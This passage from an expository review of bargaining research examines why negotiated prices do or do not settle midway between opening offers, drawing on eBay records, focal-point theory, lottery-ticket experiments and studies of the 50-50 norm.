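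### Why eBay prices were closer to the buyer's opening

Schweinsberg and his colleagues found that final prices were closer to the buyer's first offer than to the asking price. They call this a "buyer bias" and say it corrects the belief that bargainers meet in the middle. The midpoint rule clearly fails to predict prices on eBay, but the finding is less informative about concessions than it seems.

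If a third of the 26.5 million negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as in Backus and colleagues' analysis, that would be nearly 9 million deals, or about three quarters of all the sales. In each of them, the seller accepted the buyer's first offer and so conceded the entire gap. Even if all the remaining deals had closed at their opening midpoints, the average price would be much closer to the buyers' first offers.

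Immediate deals also help explain why the price followed the first offer so closely. When a seller accepts at once, a bid 10 points lower means a price 10 points lower. Low bids also succeed mainly with sellers willing to sell cheaply. An asking price on a public listing is a weaker opening than a demand made to a particular buyer, because a seller who invites offers shows everyone that they expect to take less.

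Teichmann and colleagues also tested the effect of a buyer's bid in an experiment. They asked 213 people to imagine selling a bicycle for $160 and randomly assigned them to receive an offer of $120 or $80. The sellers then accepted the offer or named a new price, and predicted the final price. Those who received the lower offer expected $116 on average, compared with $136 for the others. Lowering the offer by $40 therefore lowered the expected price by about $19, a little under half of the difference in offers, compared with 80 per cent in the eBay records.

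The opening midpoints in this experiment were $120 and $140. Sellers who did not accept at once predicted average prices of $118 and $138, about $2 below those midpoints. People seem to expect to meet in the middle once they decide to keep bargaining. But nobody in the experiment actually bargained, and only 19 of the 213 sellers accepted immediately, a far smaller share than on eBay. Sellers predicted a 59 per cent risk of impasse after the lower offer and 34 per cent after the higher one.

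In *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, researchers acted as buyers and made 3,586 offers to real sellers on eBay. Sellers accepted 43 per cent of the offers at once, answered 39 per cent with a counteroffer and rejected the other 18 per cent. They were more likely to accept higher offers. Since the researchers made all the offers, this result can't be due to low bidders being ruder or more stubborn than other buyers. It supports the view that a tough first bid makes a deal less likely, but it is weaker evidence for the exact shape of the three zones.

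### Round asking prices

Whether a seller opens with a round number can also affect the outcome. Matthew Backus, Thomas Blake and Steven Tadelis compared round asking prices on eBay with more precise ones close to them in value, in work that the economics blog Digitopoly discussed in *The last two digits of a price can signal your desperation* (2015). Items with round prices drew lower offers and sold for less, but they sold sooner and were more likely to sell.

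Backus, Blake and Tadelis interpret a round price as a signal that the seller is eager to make a deal. A patient seller has no reason to use one, because the lower offers it attracts would cost more than the faster sale is worth. An impatient seller may gladly accept a lower price to sell sooner. Whether a round price is a good opening can therefore depend on the seller's patience, even when the phones for sale are identical.

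Sellers who use round prices might have worse goods or write worse descriptions. To test this, the researchers used British listings that also appeared in searches on the American site. A price that is round in pounds looks precise once the site converts it into dollars, so American buyers saw a precise price for the same item that British buyers saw at a round price. The comparison showed that roundness itself lowered the offers. This is unusually good evidence for field data, because the currency conversion changed how the opening price looked without changing the seller or the item.

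## Explanations of settlement near the midpoint

Prices fell near the midpoint of the opening offers in several of the experiments, but not on eBay or in the Spanish game show. Bargainers may be following a rule that leads them to the midpoint, or the midpoint may be a by-product of something else. Both kinds of explanation can fit the same average price, so to choose between them we need to know how individual prices are spread, or what happens when an experimenter assigns the opening offers.

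### An average that nobody aims at

A deal normally lies between the two openings, because neither party needs to accept worse terms than the other has already offered. Suppose all bicycle sellers open at 100 and all buyers at 60, and the concession fraction is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Prices are then spread evenly from 60 to 100. The average price is 80, which is the midpoint, even though nobody pays attention to the midpoint. In a study of 100 such sales, the average would fall between 77.7 and 82.3 about 19 times in 20.

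The midpoint is the best single guess of the price, as Raiffa held, but it can still be a poor predictor. A guess of 80, the midpoint, is off by 10 on average, compared with 12.5 for 70 and 20 for 60.

In many laboratory experiments, the two roles are alike and are assigned at random. By symmetry, both sides should concede equally on average, so the average concession fraction should be one half, whatever determines the individual deals. When the roles differ, as they do for buyers and sellers on eBay, this argument gives no reason to expect the midpoint.

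Among individual deals, only a sharp peak in concession fractions at one half, well above the immediate neighbours, points to a rule of splitting the difference. If concession fractions were spread evenly, only 1 per cent would lie between 0.495 and 0.505, which in the bicycle sale means a price within 0.20 of 80. Averaging can produce a broad hump in the middle without any rule. If each price were the average of two independent numbers, both spread evenly from 60 to 100, about 2 per cent of prices would fall in that band and about 2 per cent in the band next to it. The field records have a sharp peak at one half, but it is in offers, not final prices, and most offers lie elsewhere. Averaging may therefore explain much of the pattern in final prices, even though some bargainers aim for the middle.

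### Expecting a price before opening

Bargainers may already have a price in mind when they open. If both know that similar bicycles sell for about 80, the seller may ask for 100 and the buyer may offer 60, each leaving room to negotiate. For a better bicycle that sells for 90, they might open at 110 and 70. In both cases the expected price is the midpoint of the opening offers, but only because the parties chose their offers around that price.

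Experimenters can test whether prior expectations explain the price by assigning the opening offers. If the expectation of 80 determines the price, it should stay at 80 when the experimenter makes the seller ask for 120, whereas a midpoint rule would raise it to 90. In Lipp and colleagues' experiment on the sale of a pharmaceutical plant, raising the seller's assigned demand from 23 to 31 million raised the average price by 3.9 million, almost exactly half the change in the demand. Lowering the buyer's assigned offer from 19 to 11 million reduced the price by only 2.2 million, a little over a quarter of the change in the offer. Expectations people held before the talks can't explain either price change, although they may have limited the second.

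The party that replies could still choose a counteroffer that puts the midpoint where it wants the price. A buyer who expects to pay 80 would answer a demand of 120 with an offer of 40. But when the seller's opening demand for the plant rose by 8 million, buyers raised their average counteroffer by 1 million instead of lowering it by 8 million. The startup experiment doesn't fit well either. An outside option raised the entrepreneur's share against a single investor by 5 points but moved the opening midpoint by only 1.2 points. If people had placed their openings evenly around the settlement they expected, and expected it correctly, the midpoint would also have moved by about 5 points.

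Expectations can still have a large effect on the terms. In *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, Roth and Schoumaker (1982) had 30 students play 25 rounds of a game in which pairs divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, which was $40 for one player and $10 for the other. A 50-50 division gave both the same chance of winning, while 20 tickets for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player gave both expected winnings of $8. Both players stated a demand, and then each either repeated it or accepted the other's offer.

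For the first 15 rounds, two of the three groups unknowingly played against a computer. In one group, its play led students to expect a 20-80 split. It demanded 75 to 80 tickets from the $40 players and never gave in, but it gave in to any $10 player who left it at least 20. In the other group, its play led students to expect 50-50 in a similar way. The students then played each other for ten rounds, which the table covers, and could see how each opponent had behaved in rounds 11 to 15.

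| Earlier opponents | Average share for the $40 player, when agreed | Deals at exactly 50-50 | Failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer favouring 20-80 | 27.3% | 5 of 41 | 9 of 50 |
| Other students | 43.2% | 8 of 35 | 15 of 50 |
| Computer favouring 50-50 | 49.7% | 32 of 41 | 9 of 50 |

All three groups were now playing the same game for the same prizes, yet the differences between them did not fade over the ten rounds. Students who expected 20-80 kept meeting opponents who expected it too. Each group had only ten members, who played each other repeatedly, so the exact averages are uncertain. The experiment can't show why prices fall at a midpoint, because after the opening demands a player could only hold firm or give in completely. But it shows that people can settle on different terms purely because they have learned to expect them.

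### Returning concessions

If each side feels obliged to match the other's concessions, their total concessions will be equal and they will settle midway between their opening offers, whatever those were. *Negotiation as a learning process* describes how General Electric refused to bargain this way in the 1950s and early 1960s. The company told its union what it expected the final agreement to be, and would not move unless the union produced new facts. A series of long and expensive strikes followed. Many observers blamed them on the anger of union members who had not received the usual concessions.

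If workers had cared only about the final terms, an opening offer at the expected settlement should have saved everyone time. The strikes therefore suggest that people want to see the other side make concessions. However, the union may have found the offer too low, or hoped that a strike would improve it.

A norm of equal concessions differs from a habit of moving halfway. Suppose the bicycle seller comes down from 100 to 80 while the buyer is still at 60. A buyer who matches the whole concession accepts 80, whereas one who moves halfway offers 70 and matches only half of it. When one side has conceded more than the other, equalizing total concessions would lead back to the midpoint of the opening offers, but in the records that Keniston and colleagues collected, offers at the midpoint of the two latest offers were more common. Bargainers seem to pay little attention to who has conceded more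 so far, which is evidence against a strict norm of equal concessions.

Bargainers may copy the form of the other side's last move, as insurers, claimants and eBay users did when they answered one halfway offer with another. Some of this could be personal habit. In injury claims, a party that had made a halfway offer was about 8 percentage points more likely to make another on its next turn, and on eBay about 7 points more likely. Some eBay users and some countries in the tariff talks also made halfway offers more often than chance would explain, but car dealers hardly differed from each other in how often they made them.

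### Where a retreat can stop

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) starts from the fact that most negotiations have a range of outcomes that both parties prefer to failure. For any terms in that range, at least one party would concede a little more to get a deal, and the other often knows it. The talks can therefore end only at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. But each party's expectation depends on what it thinks the other expects, and so on without end. Schelling argues that people resolve this by settling on *focal points*, which are terms that stand out from the alternatives, such as a round number, a precedent or an equal share.

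On this view, a midpoint is attractive because a bargainer can stop there. Someone who has been demanding 60 per cent and comes down to 50 "can get his heels in", but someone who comes down to 49 looks likely to keep sliding, because there is no obvious reason to stop at 49. This would explain why, in the field records, the other side was more likely to accept an offer that closed exactly half of the gap than one that closed slightly more. The larger concession may suggest that more will follow. A simple wish for fair treatment would not explain this result, since an offer slightly better than fair would also satisfy that wish.

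Schelling supported the argument with problems that two people had to solve without communicating. They could agree to divide $100 equally, but small changes in how a problem was presented led them to other divisions. When they had to share a $25 tax and knew each other's incomes, they tended to divide it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most split the tax equally. In another problem, a mediator had suggested how a finder and a loser should divide $16, and everyone rounded the suggestion to $11 and $5. Schelling concluded that such outcomes need not be especially fair. For example, splitting the difference over a kidnapper's ransom is simple but not fair.

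Real bargainers can talk, and they want different things. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review of later experiments, finds that labels can affect what people agree on, but conflicts of interest weaken the effect more than Schelling supposed. Labels are a good test of focal points because they don't change anybody's payoff. People may choose an equal split because they like equality, but they are unlikely to care about a label for its own sake.

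Another difficulty is that almost any sale has several points that stand out, which could include the opening midpoint, the latest-offer midpoint, last year's price and the nearest round number. With openings of 100 and 60, a price of 80 is both a midpoint and a round number, and Schelling noted how often people settle on round numbers. As with "reasonable" openings, the theory can't fail if an observer picks the focal point only after seeing the price.

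Alvin Roth proposed a narrower version in 1985, in a passage that Bolton and Karagözoğlu quote. He suggested that bargainers look for opening positions with some special reason to be credible, and that these positions then act as focal points for the rest of the talks. On this account, an extreme opening with no reason behind it should have less influence than one the other side can recognise as a serious claim.

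*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes the experiments that led Roth to this idea. Pairs again divided lottery tickets, but they could exchange messages and proposals until time ran out. One player's prize was $20 and the other's $5. When the $5 player did not know the other's prize, deals clustered at 50-50. When the $5 player knew both prizes, a second cluster appeared at 20-80, which gives each player expected winnings of $4. This second cluster appeared whether or not the $20 player knew both prizes.

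In a related experiment, the prizes were chips, and some players knew how many chips the other player could win but not what they were worth. The player with fewer chips could have used the same argument to ask for more tickets, but these deals stayed close to 50-50. Roth concludes that an opening's credibility depends partly on shared ideas about what counts as a good reason, and players seem to have accepted equal amounts of money as a good reason but not equal numbers of chips.

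These results don't support a simple midpoint rule. If one player opens at 50 tickets for the $20 player and the other opens at 20, the midpoint is 35, but the deals clustered at 50 and 20. Their average could still be near 35, so an average alone can't show that players settled near the midpoint. Bolton and Karagözoğlu report the opposite pattern in Gächter and Riedl's salary experiment, where most deals were compromises between an equal split and a split based on precedent. Roth's account is compatible with both results, so it doesn't predict when two credible claims will lead to a compromise.

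### What a refusal reveals

When neither party knows the other's limit, they can't aim for an equal split of the surplus. Keniston and colleagues explain how a halfway offer could still look fair to both. Suppose a seller asks for 100 and the buyer refuses and offers 50. A buyer who values the item at less than 100 would have refused whatever they believed about the seller. A buyer who values it at more than 100 might have accepted, for instance if they believed the seller would never ask for less. So 100 is the highest value that the seller can't rule out from the refusal, whatever a rational buyer believed.

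The buyer can reason the same way once the seller has refused 50. A seller with a limit above 50 would always have refused, but a seller with a lower limit might have accepted, so 50 is the lowest limit that the buyer can't rule out. Both can therefore treat 50 to 100 as the possible surplus, and 75 divides it equally. If the seller then comes down to 90, and the buyer refuses and offers 70, the range shrinks to 70 to 90 and the fair price becomes 80. Unlike a norm of equal concessions, this argument explains why people look at the latest offers instead of the openings.

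The range can differ greatly from the real surplus. If the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 80, a price of 75 gives the seller 15 and the buyer 5. If the limits are 55 and 70, the buyer can't accept 75, although any price between 55 and 70 would benefit both.

The argument also assumes that people learn from refusals but ignore the size of the counteroffer. A buyer who answers 100 with 95 surely reveals something different from one who answers with 50. Keniston and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a yes or no is much easier to interpret than a number. They also point out that the offers themselves would not produce the same range. A buyer who offers 50 presumably values the item at 50 or more, but the offer sets no upper limit on that value.

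A laboratory experiment by Huang and others, cited by Keniston and colleagues, provides some support. Buyers made a single offer without knowing the seller's cost. The most common offer was exactly halfway between the buyer's own value and the seller's lowest possible cost. So people split a range of possible surplus when they can't observe the actual surplus. But these buyers used their private value, whereas the argument about refusals relies only on what both sides have seen.

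Keniston and colleagues also asked whether halfway offers could be an equilibrium between two fully rational parties. They found such an equilibrium when the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If waiting a round reduces a deal's value by 10 per cent, the seller opens at about 35.5, the buyer counters at 32.3 and the seller then proposes the midpoint, 33.9. Later offers keep halving the gap. Buyers who value the item at more than 50 accept the first offer, those between 32.3 and 50 make the counteroffer, and the rest leave.

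A threat sustains this equilibrium. If a party makes any other offer, the opponent concludes that the party is as desperate for a deal as anyone could be, and bargains accordingly. But the same threat could make both parties follow a rule of conceding 60 per cent of the gap instead of half, so the theory permits halfway offers without predicting them. The equilibrium contradicts the argument about refusals, because a buyer who values the item at 45 refuses a price of 35.5. It also prevents many deals that would benefit both parties. For example, a seller with a cost of 40 leaves immediately, even if the buyer would pay 90.

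A simpler possibility is that people choose the midpoint because it is easy to calculate. Keniston and colleagues object that this would not explain why the other side accepts halfway offers more readily, or why experienced dealers and insurers make them. The objection is reasonable, but a midpoint that is easy for one party to calculate is also easy for the other to recognise, so ease of calculation could be part of what makes it focal.

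### The pull of 50-50

When both parties know the total, they may aim for half of it without considering the offers. If two people dividing 10 dollars each open by asking for 8, the midpoint between their offers gives them 5 each, as it would if they had each asked for 6. Symmetric openings always put the midpoint at the equal split, so when they lead to a 50-50 deal, we can't tell whether the parties were aiming for the midpoint or the equal split.

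In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) measured how strongly bargainers are drawn to the equal split by giving the two parties different outside options, which subjects earned by performing a simple, repetitive task. Standard theories predict that each party will get the value of its outside option plus half of what remains. With 100 to divide and outside options of 40 and 10, 50 remains, so the predicted split is 65-35. If the first party's outside option rises to 60, the prediction becomes 75-25. Each extra unit of a party's outside option should raise its own payoff by half a unit and reduce the other's by the same amount.

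In some pairs, the two parties each made one demand at the same time, while other pairs bargained freely for a fixed time. In about a quarter of the negotiations, one party's outside option was worth more than half of the total, so that party would have earned less from a 50-50 split than from walking away.

| | Neither loses by agreeing to 50-50 | One party would lose by agreeing to 50-50 |
|---|---|---|
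| One demand each | Responded far too little to outside options | Responded more, but well below the prediction |
| Free bargaining | Responded more than with single demands, but less than predicted | Responded about as much as predicted |

Even people who had earned a better bargaining position often failed to use it fully when an equal split was available. They responded as predicted only when they could bargain freely and a 50-50 split meant a loss for one side. Anbarci and Feltovich call the equal split a "security blanket". It may be most useful when each party has only one chance to make a demand, because incompatible demands leave both with their outside options.

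Bargainers can settle on an equal split even when one of them loses money by doing so. In an experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer that Anbarci and Feltovich discuss, a substantial number of pairs divided the total equally even though one party could get about four fifths of it without an agreement. These subjects bargained face to face and signed a joint record of their agreement, which may have made it embarrassing to insist on more. Exact equality also seems especially appealing. When Güth and others let people choose between demanding 85 per cent and one alternative, fewer demanded 85 if the alternative was 50 than if it was 45 or 55. A general dislike of unequal splits would not explain why 50 attracted more people than 45. Anbarci and Feltovich leave open whether the appeal comes from fairness or from the equal split being a focal point.

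An equal-split norm can make talks fail more often when only one party knows the total. Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments*, calculated how often talks should fail in the ten-second game when the sum is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 6. If the players always insist on an equal split, some talks must fail, because otherwise the informed player would understate the sum. By their formula, about 36 per cent of talks fail. If the uninformed player accepts 2 dollars whenever the sum is more than 4, the failure rate falls to 20 per cent.

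The equal-split norm can explain 50-50 deals in laboratory games with a known total, but not halfway offers for used cars, where neither side knows the surplus. It also predicts that changing an opening offer will not change the split, but in the startup experiment, where the total was known, investors who demanded more ended up with larger final shares.

### Why openings do not become ever more extreme

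If every deal settled at the midpoint between the opening offers, a seller could gain 10 by asking for 20 more, and could keep gaining by asking for still more. Critics of arbitration in labour disputes raised this problem, arguing that if an arbitrator splits the difference between the last offers, each side does better by holding an extreme position. In ordinary bargaining, nobody imposes the midpoint when talks fail. An equally extreme counteroffer would restore the old midpoint, but neither side would have reason to moderate, since whoever did so alone would lose, so something else must deter extreme openings.

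The risk of impasse is the obvious candidate for what limits a seller's opening demand. Suppose that a deal is 90 per cent likely and would bring the seller a gain of 5. Under the midpoint rule, asking for 1 more raises that gain by 0.5, which is worth 0.45 on average. The higher demand no longer raises the seller's expected gain if it reduces the chance of a deal by a little over 8 percentage points. If the gain is already 15, a fall of 3 points is enough. So even if each extra unit reduced the chance of a deal by the same amount, the seller would eventually have no reason to ask for more.

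In the games of Roth's lottery experiment where players could not be sure what their opponent knew, $5 players who knew both prizes demanded more and got better terms, but they also failed to agree more often. These effects roughly cancelled out, so their average payoff was no higher than that of $5 players who knew only their own prize. Failures were most common, at 33 per cent, when the $20 player did not know the other's prize and the $5 player did not know that the $20 player lacked this information. A $20 player who doubted that the other prize was only $5 was then being honest, but the $5 player could not tell whether the doubt was real or a tactic.

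The risk of impasse explains the startup experiment less well, because single investors who demanded more could expect to earn more even after allowing for the additional failures to agree. That risk was too small to explain why other investors demanded less, unless those who opened high also differed in other ways.

Anger can make people refuse deals that would benefit them. In Lipp and colleagues' plant sale, more than a quarter of the pairs failed to agree after the buyer's lowest opening offer, although every pair could have gained from a deal. The sellers may have been offended, or may have wrongly concluded that no acceptable price existed. But every pair reached a deal after the seller's highest opening offer, so an extreme opening doesn't always provoke a refusal.

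Extreme openings can also lose their influence without causing an impasse. In the injury claims that Keniston and colleagues studied, the plaintiff's first demand was often far above the eventual settlement, yet 94 per cent of the talks succeeded. When the plaintiff opened, insurers rarely answered with half the demand, unlike many buyers on eBay. Half of an enormous demand may be more than the insurer expects a court to award, or the insurer may not take the demand seriously. Keniston and colleagues offer the same two explanations for why halfway offers are rarer after extreme openings in other settings, but they can't separate the two using their records.

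The plant sale helps to distinguish between the explanations because the researchers chose both parties' limits. When buyers opened at 11 million, the average counteroffer was 25.9 million and the midpoint was about 18.5 million. Both parties could have accepted that price, since the seller's limit was 17 million and the buyer's was 25 million. Yet the pairs that agreed settled at 20.3 million on average, so the buyers' low openings had lost some of their influence. The parties' limits alone can't explain that, so anger or a loss of credibility may have contributed.
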